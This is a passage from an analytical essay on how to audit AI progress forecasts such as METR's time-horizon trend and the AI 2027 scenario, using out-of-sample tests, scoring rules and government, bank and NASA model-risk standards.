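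The rules also lack a pass mark, so two auditors can apply them to the same model and disagree. Saltelli and colleagues want the people affected by a decision to take part, but whoever chooses the participants can influence the result. They acknowledge that an audit can start from the wrong question, and that opponents of a policy can exaggerate uncertainty as easily as its supporters can hide it. Tobacco companies exaggerated the uncertainty in the evidence on smoking, and some critics of a 2006 US proposal on risk assessment said that transparency would become a way to slow regulation. Every AI forecast has assumptions that nobody can prove, so an opponent of AI regulation could use the seven rules to keep demanding more analysis indefinitely.

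## Comparing the model with what happened

Sensitivity tests show how much a forecast depends on its assumptions, but finding out whether those assumptions were right requires comparing the forecast with what happened. The most important events in AI forecasts, such as the automation of AI research, have not happened yet. An auditor can still test a model on past data that its makers did not use, check its predictions for the next year or two, and compare its accuracy with that of a much simpler forecast.

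For an out-of-sample test, the auditor picks a cut-off date, fits the model to data from before it, and compares the predictions with what followed. In February 2025 the best AI systems had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. A forecaster who extended METR's long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, would have predicted 2 hours 26 minutes for that November. One who used the 4.5-month doubling time from the AI 2027 model would have predicted 4 hours. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The faster trend came much closer, but both predictions are within METR's wide error bars.

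The auditor has to use the data as they stood at the cut-off. METR's figure for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR changed its tasks, so a test that mixes old and new figures partly measures the change of tasks. Hindsight is harder to remove, because someone who builds a model in 2026 and sets aside the 2025 data still knows roughly what happened in 2025 and will tend to discard versions that get it wrong. Predictions published before the event avoid this problem.

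A test may also have to run for years before it can separate two models. The two curves from the AI 2027 model reach Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder three years apart, but they are close at first. Both start from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. After one year, the horizon is about 95 minutes if every doubling takes equally long, and about 115 minutes if each takes 10% less time than the last. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to tell these apart. After two years, the horizons are 10 hours and 38 hours, which METR could probably distinguish if it had enough long tasks by then.

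### How much one outcome can show

Before scoring a forecast, an auditor needs to know exactly what the forecaster predicted. Several newspapers compared the year in the title of *AI 2027* with the authors' later median dates and reported a long delay. The AI Futures Project objected that 2027 had been the most likely year, not the median. The most likely year can easily have a probability well below half. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

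Even a clearly stated probability is hard to test with one event. Lifland's original program gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected program gave about 30%. If a superhuman coder arrives by then, that favours the original by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.55 / 0.30, or 1.8 to 1. If none arrives, that favours the corrected program by 0.70 / 0.45, or 1.6 to 1. A reader who started with equal confidence in both would end up either 65% confident in the original or 61% confident in the corrected one. The original also contained a programming error, so a correct forecast from it would have been partly luck.

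When predictions are independent, their ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose two models give chances of 55% and 30% to every event in a long series, and one of the models is right. Each event that happens adds ln(0.55 / 0.30) = 0.606 in favour of the 55% model, and each that doesn't happen subtracts ln(0.70 / 0.45) = 0.442. If the true chance is 55%, the average gain per event is

0.55 × 0.606 − 0.45 × 0.442 = 0.13.

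To reach odds of 20 to 1, an auditor needs a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 23 events on average. The number is nearly the same if the 30% model is right. The auditor would need about 60 events to have a nine-in-ten chance of reaching those odds.

Bolder predictions are much more informative. If one model had given 95% and the other 5%, a single event would favour one of them by 19 to 1. Related predictions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, because the same cause can make several of them come true together. By the formula used earlier for neighbouring regions, 15 predictions with a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

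### Comparing forecasters with a simple guess

A forecast can come close to the truth and still be no better than an effortless guess. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mostly through its newsletter and social media. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

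The last column of the table shows the median forecast's error as a percentage of the error from predicting no change. A value below 100% means the median forecast was more accurate.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error relative to predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 4% |
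| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 26% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 43% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 56% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 786% |

The respondents did very well on two benchmarks and reasonably well on two more. On public concern, they did almost eight times worse than a forecast of no change. For quantities that usually grow, extending the recent trend gives a fairer comparison, because a forecast of no change is too easy to beat. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

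For yes-or-no questions, forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for hacking, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for AI acting autonomously. The median answers were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three ratings went up. The score is

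(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26.

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the medians give no evidence of it.

The survey also shows why a forecaster's good record of predicting benchmark scores can't settle when AI will take over most work. People who expected this by 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark progress than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's slight lead could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that someone may expect a late date because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of real work, and still agree about next year's scores with people who expect an early one.

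### The graded record of AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario contains many dated predictions, and its authors have done most of the grading. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had AI companies reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so on a simple count the pace up to then was about a third.

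Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, and computation grew mostly on schedule. The authors' worst benchmark prediction was for SWE-bench Verified. They expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, so a prediction of no change would have been about four times closer.

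The authors averaged the results by category and found that events had moved at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, which they summarised as roughly 65%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computation, which they consider less central than what AI can do. They disclosed both results and chose the less flattering one, which is reassuring because they were grading their own work. But the choice makes a big difference to the forecast. In the scenario, AI begins to take over its own development about 21 months after publication. At 58% of the scenario's pace, this would take 36 months and happen in spring 2028. At 84%, it would take 25 months and happen in spring 2027.

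Some grades depend on what counts as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulated run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the scenario's website, which the authors had drawn incorrectly. A reader in April 2025 would have seen only the website's curve.

Other grades depend on estimates that have since changed. The authors first estimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 before a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project told a reader that they later decided this estimate was too high, and that the speedup in late 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for early 2025. The low grade therefore reflects both the mistaken starting estimate and the progress made since.

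The authors found most of the scenario's descriptions of AI to be on schedule, though these are easier to interpret generously. They had predicted that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, which seems right. They had also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was closer to zero to two months. Finally, they had predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would happen again only if users provoked them. They couldn't decide whether the "MechaHitler" incident, which users had partly prompted, was a counterexample.

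An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was much more positive. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late, and called the early predictions "substantially vindicated". But the scenario had run for only five months by the end of August, so a one-month delay means events moved at about 83% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's 21 months would take just over 25.

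### How the grade changed in 2026

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the overall pace to roughly 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. The rise alone doesn't show that AI progress had sped up, because the update also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computation predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but a record of accuracy should keep them, including the miss on SWE-bench Verified.

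They acknowledged several new errors. The scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which had apparently not happened, and they doubted that leading AI companies had reached the predicted level of security. Their biggest error was on public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen to measure it. The scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was much more accurate.

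Kokotajlo forecast when coding would be automated in three ways, using time horizons, company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. He was struck that all three gave nearly the same date, and that the pace of *AI 2027* implied a similar one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he chose the key inputs for all three methods. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased.

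The latest assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), was published on 10 November. It reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI was speeding up progress by as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. All the authors now expected AI to outperform the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They had published the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

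In August, the research speed-up was far behind the other graded quantities. Three months later, a closely related quantity was apparently well ahead of schedule. Some of this change may be real acceleration, but METR's range is wide, and the earlier grades relied mostly on surveys and the authors' judgement. Because one new estimate of one quantity can change the overall pace so much, an auditor should put little weight on that pace.

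In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, since measurements of past progress are noisy and a small change in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the predicted date by a lot. He also thought people should have reacted months earlier to what AI companies were saying about their own progress.

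These forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2030. His median for automated coding then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Large revisions aren't necessarily a fault, because a forecaster who uses evidence well should revise in both directions. If outsiders can predict the direction of the next revision, the forecaster has overlooked some evidence.

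### What the pace can't test

The pace measures how quickly the early part of the scenario is coming true. Converting it into a date requires assuming that the rest of the scenario will unfold as described, only slower or faster. The authors know this assumption is too simple. In their first grading, a steady pace of 65% would have put the start of the takeoff in late 2027, but they moved it to mid-2028 because they expected slower growth in computation and in the number of human researchers.

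The predictions graded so far also mostly concern the period before AI does most AI research. Someone who thinks automated research will soon hit a shortage of chips could have made the same predictions for 2025 and earned the same grades. The November estimate is closer to the disputed part of the forecast, because it concerns how much AI is already speeding up its own development.

Since August, the authors have also stated explicitly that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to score. If a government slows AI development and automated coding arrives two years later than forecast, nobody will know whether it would otherwise have arrived on time.

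A grader can decide in advance what would count as failure. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge, and specifies what evidence would change each verdict. *AI 2027* could likewise specify what evidence would count against its estimate of the research speed-up before making the next one.

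Forecasts are just as often too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong records in forecasting contests, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. Those experts' median date for AGI was 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming AGI arrives this century. By contrast, people who expected AGI soon had predicted somewhat faster progress for 2025 than occurred. Neither group's record measures how benchmark scores translate into replacing human work, so it would be a mistake to use these errors to choose a date in between, such as 2040.

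### Whether a model can ever be proved right

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that no number of successful predictions can prove that a model of a natural system is true. They used "verification" to mean proof of truth, which is much stronger than checking that code matches its description. Such proof is possible in a closed system, like a piece of mathematics, where everything relevant is known. Natural systems are open, so modellers never have all the inputs and fill the gaps with assumptions, and something they left out can always affect the result.

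Correct predictions don't prove that a model is right, because several models can make the same prediction and errors can cancel out. In the small model from the first section, month-long tasks arrive after five doublings of about 6 months each, or 30 months. A model that wrongly assumed 7.5 doublings of 4 months each would also give 30 months. If month-long tasks arrive on that date, both predictions are correct, even though the second model has the wrong doubling time and number of doublings. Oreskes and her colleagues concluded that evidence can only partly confirm such models, and that models are most useful for challenging ideas and showing where more research is needed.

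The usual reply is that a model doesn't have to be true to be useful for a decision. The ecologist Edward Rykiel argued in *Testing ecological models* (1996) that validation means showing that a model meets stated performance requirements for its intended use. A government that wants a year's warning before AI can carry out a certain kind of cyber attack could require that a model's past forecasts gave at least that much warning in, say, eight cases out of ten. An auditor can check this without deciding whether the model's equations are true.

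This reply works well when the intended use resembles the conditions of the test. METR's trend is based on years of data, so an auditor could check how well it forecasts horizons one year ahead. The reply helps much less with forecasts of what happens after AI automates research, because every test so far comes from a world in which people did most of the work. Oreskes and her colleagues raised the same difficulty, that a system can change in ways that make its past a poor guide. An AI forecasting model can therefore be fit for tracking progress but untested on the question that interests people most.

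### Simulated people and untried policies

A simulation that uses language-model agents to represent a population also models an open system, and researchers disagree about what to compare it with. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed the published simulations and found that many studies relied only on whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable. A language model learns from human writing, so its agents should converse believably even when they make decisions that real people wouldn't. Larooij and Törnberg thought that even the more careful studies had not shown that their simulations were adequate for their purpose.

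A better comparison uses real people's answers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then played that person. The agents matched their person's answers to a large social survey about 69% of the time. The people gave the same answers two weeks later only about 81% of the time, so the researchers report an accuracy of 69 / 81, or 85%. This adjustment is sensible because no simulation can be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves. But matching survey answers doesn't show that the agents can predict what people will do, which is what a planner wants to know.

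Researchers can also check whether agents reproduce the results of past experiments. If the results were published before the language model's training ended, the model may have learned them, so the auditor needs experiments that are newer or unpublished. Checking the agents against these experiments is an out-of-sample test whose cut-off is the end of the model's training data.

Agents that predict individuals accurately can still misrepresent how a crowd behaves. Suppose that, on average, 30% of 1,000 residents ignore an evacuation order. If they decide independently, between about 270 and 330 will stay 95% of the time. If they copy their neighbours, the average may still be 300, but almost everyone may leave on one occasion and 800 may stay on another. Testing individual answers can't distinguish these cases, and the number of buses needed depends on which is right. Luo and colleagues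 list such crowd effects among the unsolved problems, along with agents that behave like stereotypes of the groups they represent.

Past records can also be misleading. Luo and colleagues point out that data on marginalised groups often reflect discriminatory policies. If officials used to turn eligible immigrants away from a benefit, a simulation that predicts few immigrant claimants will match the records but underestimate how many would claim if they were treated fairly. They want modellers to compare such simulations with people's own accounts as well. They also remark in passing that many commercial products that simulate audiences are designed for short-term marketing and design questions, don't disclose how their agents work, and offer little help with calibration or estimating uncertainty.

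Predictions about policies that nobody adopts are still the hardest to check. If officials reject a policy because a simulation predicts it will fail, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Banks have a similar problem because they learn whether applicants will repay only by lending to them. Statisticians have methods for dealing with this, but Luo and colleagues argue that the methods either don't work for simulated policies or don't apply to them.

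Even the policies that officials adopt give a distorted measure of the simulation's accuracy. Suppose ten policies would each raise employment by 5 points, and the simulation's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 8 points on average. If officials adopt that policy, employment will rise by only 5 points, and the simulation will appear to exaggerate. An auditor who saw only the adopted policy could not distinguish this unbiased simulation from one that does exaggerate.

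A pilot can provide some of the missing evidence. After the modellers publish their predictions, officials could try several policies in randomly chosen districts, including some that the simulation predicts will fail. An auditor could then compare the simulation's errors with those of a simple guess, such as the average effect of similar policies elsewhere. This is practical for job training or a new benefit form. Nobody can run a pilot of a national evacuation or an international agreement to slow AI development, so an auditor would have to check those simulations against other events, which differ in ways the auditor can't measure.

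## What established standards require

Officials who want to rely on an AI forecast can draw on existing standards to audit it. British civil servants, American bank regulators and NASA engineers have all written standards for judging whether a model is good enough for a decision. They had rail contracts, loans and spacecraft in mind, but most of their requirements also make sense for AI forecasts.

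### A cancelled rail franchise

The British standard exists because of an expensive mistake in a competition the Department for Transport ran in 2012 to choose a train operator for the West Coast Main Line. Each bidder had to arrange a loan facility to reduce the risk that the train company would default, and the department used its GDP Resilience Model to work out how big the loan should be. On 3 October, after the department had chosen FirstGroup, the transport secretary cancelled the competition because of what *The Laidlaw Inquiry* calls "significant technical flaws".

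The department confused real values with nominal ones, which include inflation, in its model, according to Mondaq's *InterCity West Coast report of the Laidlaw Inquiry*. At 3% inflation, £100 million in today's prices becomes £134 million in ten years, so this mistake could make a loan a quarter too small. The department also used inconsistent elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another. ICAEW's *Lessons for the private sector* quotes the inquiry's findings that the loans were much too small to meet the department's own target for defaults, and that its checks were inadequate for such an important model.

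The competition would have failed even with better arithmetic, because the department based the final loan requirements on its own view of the right amount, treated bidders inconsistently, and gave the minister inaccurate reports of how it had calculated the figures. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) also lists unclear responsibilities and stretched resources among the causes.

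The heads of the civil service then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how departments checked their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) made eight recommendations. Departments should check every important model as thoroughly as its risks warrant, and say so openly if they run out of time to do this. Each model should have one senior owner, who confirms that the people using the results understand the main assumptions and limits. The review also found wide agreement that analysts need support to refuse when someone wants to rely on a result more than the model justifies. One department held regular meetings where every modeller had to bring an error and explain what went wrong.

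A cross-government working group turned this advice into detailed guidance, the AQuA Book, in 2015. The current edition dates from 2025.

### Who must comply, and how a model fails

The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025) covers anyone who commissions, produces, uses or checks analysis for the British government. A department that hires an outside modeller is still accountable for meeting the standard. The word "shall" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation, which people must follow or explain why they haven't. The requirements are fairly few. Someone other than the analyst must formally check every analysis, and the analyst must document the work and describe any limits on its use.

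A model therefore fails if nobody but its builder has checked it, however good it is. But the guidance sets no fixed threshold for quality, and it states that no single document can settle whether an analysis is good enough for its purpose.

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so these rules seem to cover its estimate of how quickly AI systems are getting better at hacking. The institute described the limits of this estimate, but not until a month after the ministers' letter to firms. The Government Analysis Function also recommends that whoever commissions an analysis understand and apply its limits. The letter seems inconsistent with that recommendation, unless the ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, had other advice.

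The American bank guidance has much less force than its reputation suggests. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 version, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the law firm Davis Polk describes as more principles-based. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

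So a model can't formally fail the bank guidance. Each bank sets its own limits for acceptable performance, and a model that misses them may need adjusting or rebuilding. The guidance doesn't cover simple arithmetic, so it might not apply to the small model from the first section, which only multiplies a doubling time by five. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a population simulated by language-model agents.

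NASA developed its *Standard for Models and Simulations* after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The current edition (2024) has 43 requirements and is meant for models that support decisions that could significantly affect human safety or the success of a mission. However, each programme has to adopt the standard in its own rules, and it can drop individual requirements with permission from a designated technical authority.

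Most of the 43 requirements cover what a team must record rather than what it must do. A technical review is optional, for example, but a team that holds one must keep the findings. However, the team must verify and validate the model, and rate the model and its results on eleven factors, such as where the inputs came from and how much the results change when the inputs change slightly. The ratings run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4, according to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*.

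The standard sets no minimum rating. Each project chooses its own thresholds in advance, and the team must tell decision makers how far the model falls below them. A model rated 0 for the origin of its inputs can therefore comply, but failing to disclose a known defect breaches the standard even if the model is better.

Similar guidance exists for medical and environmental models. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its V&V 40 standard for models of medical devices in 2018, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued related advice to device makers in 2023. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 guidance on environmental models recommends peer review, checks on data quality, comparison with the real system, and analysis of sensitivity and uncertainty. Neither agency's guidance is binding.

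Even a binding standard achieves little if nobody enforces it. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) examined British practice nine years after Macpherson's review. Departments had 962 models they considered business-critical, but no single body was responsible for ensuring that the models met the standard. In the case studies, the person checking a model usually worked in the same team as the person who had built it. Most departments presented a single best estimate with little analysis of its uncertainty.

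In one department's accounts for 2020–21, the National Audit Office found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified. The department corrected the errors before publishing the accounts. Formal checks can also miss errors, as the Department for Education's did with school funding for 2024–25, according to the AQuA Book. A statement that a model complies with a standard is therefore weak evidence without the records to support it.

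### Purpose and limits on use

All these standards start from what the model is for. NASA has the clearest procedure. Before building a model, the team writes down its intended use, including the decisions it will inform. After testing, the team records the permissible uses, which may be narrower than the intended use if some assumptions proved too crude or some tests failed. When someone later proposes a specific use, the team compares it with the permissible ones and accepts or rejects it.

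For example, the permissible uses of METR's time horizon trend might include tracking progress on software tasks and comparing one year's AI systems with the next year's. If an employment ministry proposed to use the trend to predict when programmers will lose their jobs, an analyst following NASA's procedure would have to compare that use with the permissible ones, then reject it or record why it was acceptable.

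NASA lets people use a model beyond its tested range, but they must attach a warning to the results. The warning must include the limit they exceeded, by how much, and an assessment of the consequences. Someone forecasting what happens after AI automates research might warn that all the test data come from years when people did most of the research, that the forecast extends several years beyond that period, and that the error could be large in either direction.

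The bank regulators also observe that a sound model is still risky if people misuse it. They advise banks to do extra analysis before using a model for a new purpose.

The Government Analysis Function suggests giving a model a "sunset date", after which nobody should use it without a review. NASA requires guidance on when changes in the real world make a model obsolete. For a forecast based on time horizons, the sunset date could be the release of METR's next set of tasks, because the new tasks may change the starting horizon.

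### Independent challenge and a record of assumptions

The AQuA Book divides the work among four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis, the analyst does it, the assurer checks it, and the approver decides whether the checks were good enough. One person can fill several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. For a simple calculation the assurer might be a colleague, while a complex and risky model might need an outside auditor.

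Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, "effective challenge" requires challengers with enough expertise to find the problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. Titotal, who audited the AI 2027 model, clearly had the expertise and the independence. But the forecasters were free to reject most of the criticisms, and they did, though they may well have been right to reject many of them. In a bank that followed the guidance, someone other than the model's developers would have had the standing to insist on changes.

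The standards also call for modellers to write down their assumptions. The AQuA Book recommends that they keep a log in which they describe each assumption, estimate its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who approved it. The table shows what the log entry for one assumption in the original AI 2027 model might have looked like.

| Item in the log | Entry |
|---|---|
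| Assumption | In superexponential runs, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last |
| Effect | Cuts the wait for a horizon of 20,000 hours from 73 months to 37, before other adjustments |
| Reliability | A judgement, not a measurement |
| Date | April 2025 |
| Reason for choosing 10% | None given |
| Made by | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| Approved by | Nobody, since no client commissioned the forecast |

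The entry takes a few minutes to write and would have drawn attention to the problem that titotal needed an algebraic derivation to explain. The assumption halves the wait, and the log contains no reason for the number. Modellers can't log assumptions they don't know they have made, such as the probably unintended delay in Macy and Sato's program.

NASA requires anyone who reports a result to a decision maker to give a numerical estimate of its uncertainty, describe the uncertainty in words, or state clearly that no estimate exists. This rule prevents a modeller from presenting a bare number and letting the reader assume it is precise. The report must also include the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model.

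### Effort in proportion to the stakes

No government department could apply all these checks to every spreadsheet, so the standards scale the effort to the risk, which depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The Government Analysis Function notes that more checking can make an error less likely, but that analysts can rarely change the harm because they don't control what the decision is about.

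A simple formula shows how the parts fit together:

benefit of checking = reduction in the chance of an error × chance that the error changes the decision × cost of a wrong decision.

Suppose a check costs £50,000 and reduces the chance of a serious error from 20% to 5%. If the error would certainly change the decision, and the wrong decision would cost £10 million, the check is worth 0.15 × £10 million, or £1.5 million. If the wrong decision would cost only £100,000, the check is worth £15,000 and the department should skip it. If the wrong decision would cost £10 million but the model is one of many sources of evidence, so that an error would change the decision only one time in ten, the check is worth £150,000. That justifies spending £50,000 on it, but not £200,000.

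NASA considers the model's influence on a decision and the consequence of that decision. The V&V 40 standard for medical devices combines the same two considerations. Banks judge a model's importance by its purpose and by how much business depends on it. The AQuA Book lists more factors, including the complexity of the analysis, the effect on the public, and whether anyone has tried the method before, since a new method needs more checking than a familiar one.

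The AQuA Book also suggests how analysts should respond to each risk rating. They can accept a low risk, but should accept a medium risk only if the commissioner agrees. They should not accept a high risk, and have to reduce it, pass it to someone else, or stop using the analysis. If there is no alternative, the commissioner should fully understand the risk before going ahead.

A model can become more important without changing. METR's trend began as a research finding and came up at a congressional hearing within about a year. The Federal Reserve advises banks to keep a list of models that currently seem unimportant and to watch for conditions that would make them important. A government could do the same with the AI forecasts its officials cite, and have a forecast thoroughly checked when a number from it first appears in a draft regulation.

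### A forecast that triggers a licensing rule

Suppose a government agency decides to require a licence for AI companies' largest training runs as soon as a forecast gives a 30% chance of automated AI research within two years. The agency plans to make the forecast with the AI Futures Model, the successor to the AI 2027 timelines model.

The influence of the model is as high as it can be, because the rule takes effect when the program prints a certain number and no official has to weigh anything else. To rate the cost of an error, let N be the cost of licensing if automated research doesn't arrive within two years, and M the extra harm from having no licences if it does. With a probability p of arrival, licensing is worthwhile when

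p × M > (1 − p) × N.

At a threshold of 30%, the two sides are equal when M is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times N. The agency has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that acting too late is about 2.3 times as bad as acting needlessly. If it thinks acting too late is ten times as bad, the threshold should be 1/11, or about 9%. The log should also record this assumption, which the agency made rather than the modellers.

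A needless rule could delay an entire industry, and a late one would leave the government without the oversight it wanted. Because the model strongly influences the decision and an error would have serious consequences, it clearly belongs in the AQuA Book's high-risk category.

An error could also easily change the decision. If an agency had set a threshold of a 40% probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, the original AI 2027 program would have triggered its rule and the corrected one would not have.

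Even chance variation matters when a rule depends on a single number. Suppose a rule takes effect at 30%, the model's exact answer is 28%, and the agency uses only 1,000 Monte Carlo runs. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the program will print 30% or more about 8% of the time. Someone who wanted the rule to take effect could try 20 different random seeds and would have about an 80% chance of finding one that gives such a result. NASA requires a team to record its criteria for accepting a model, and here those criteria would have to fix the seed or require far more runs.

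The agency would also have to specify whether it means Kokotajlo's or Lifland's inputs, and whether to count the adjustments Lifland later made by judgement. These choices could determine whether the rule takes effect.

The table lists the main checks and whether the AI Futures Model already meets them.

| Check | Who asks for it | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed use fits the model's stated purpose | All three | No. Triggering a legal duty would be a new use |
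| Someone other than the modellers has checked it | AQuA Book, banks | Partly. Critics audited the earlier model, but no assurer reports to the agency |
| Each important assumption has a recorded reason | All three | Partly. The website explains the equations, but many values are intuitive guesses |
| The code does what the description says | AQuA Book, NASA | Not shown. The announcement names no code repository |
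| The results match reality well enough for this use | All three | No. Nobody has yet seen AI research become automated |
| Decision makers get an estimate of uncertainty | AQuA Book, NASA | Yes. The model produces a range of dates, and Lifland publishes his adjustments |
| The report describes known limits | All three | Mostly. Lifland names several factors the model leaves out |
| Someone has compared past forecasts with outcomes | Banks | Partly. The authors graded the *AI 2027* scenario, which came before this model |
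| Someone records and reviews each change | All three | Partly. The authors mark corrections, but the website could change without notice |

The forecasters did better than many government departments on some of these requirements, especially uncertainty. It would be unfair to criticise them for the first "no", because they never offered the model as a legal trigger. The agency could fix most of the gaps by asking for the code, paying an independent team to verify it, saving one version for official use, and having someone complete the assumptions log.

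The agency could not compare the model with past cases of automated AI research, however much it spent, so it would have to reduce the model's influence instead. The Government Analysis Function accepts less checking of an individual analysis when it is only one part of a broad evidence base, though the evidence as a whole still needs thorough checks. For example, the rule could require both a forecast of 30% and direct evidence from AI companies that their systems already do a certain share of the research.

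The extra evidence helps only if it is independent. If the agency added a second forecast that also started from METR's time horizons, an error in those horizons would affect both forecasts. To address this problem, the Federal Reserve advises banks to assess the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods.

None of the three standards would automatically stop the agency from going ahead with its original plan. Under the AQuA Book, the head of the agency could accept the high risk after a full explanation. Under NASA's standard, the agency could request a waiver of a requirement and attach a warning. The bank regulators' standard has no enforceable rules. All three make it harder to use a weak model without knowing it is weak, but they leave the decision to the people in charge.

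### Where the standards fit badly

Banks can test many of their models against thousands of outcomes. Suppose a bank predicts that 2% of its 10,000 loans will default this year. If defaults are independent, it should see about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. If the true rate is 3%, it will see about 300, seven standard deviations too many, and will know within a year that the model is wrong. Recessions weaken this test because they make many borrowers default together. But someone who forecasts when AI research will become automated has only one outcome to check the forecast against, and it comes after the decision that relied on the forecast.

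When the real system isn't available, NASA lets a team compare its model with a similar system or a more detailed model. Neither option helps much with AI forecasts, because it is unclear which past technology resembles automated research closely enough, and the available models borrow from one another, as Kwa's did from the AI Futures Model.

The AQuA Book's advice on new methods has the same difficulty. It recommends more checking for untried methods and says confidence should grow with repeated testing. That works for a new way of forecasting school enrolment, which analysts can test every September.

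The standards allow expert judgement, and the Federal Reserve suggests checking that judgement by comparing a model's results with real outcomes. An agency could do this for short-term predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but it might then wrongly place more trust in the long-term predictions of whoever did well. The 2025 forecasting survey showed that people with very different expectations about the arrival of advanced AI can predict next year's benchmarks about equally well.

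An agency may struggle to find reviewers who are both independent and expert. The field is small, and many of its members have worked together, cited one another's estimates or argued publicly about them. The agency might do better to hire a statistician or software engineer from another field to check the code and data, and to ask several AI researchers with opposing views to comment on the assumptions.

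AI forecasts also change faster than most official models. If a full review takes three months, the agency could easily finish checking a version that has already been abandoned, much as happened when titotal reviewed the AI 2027 model.

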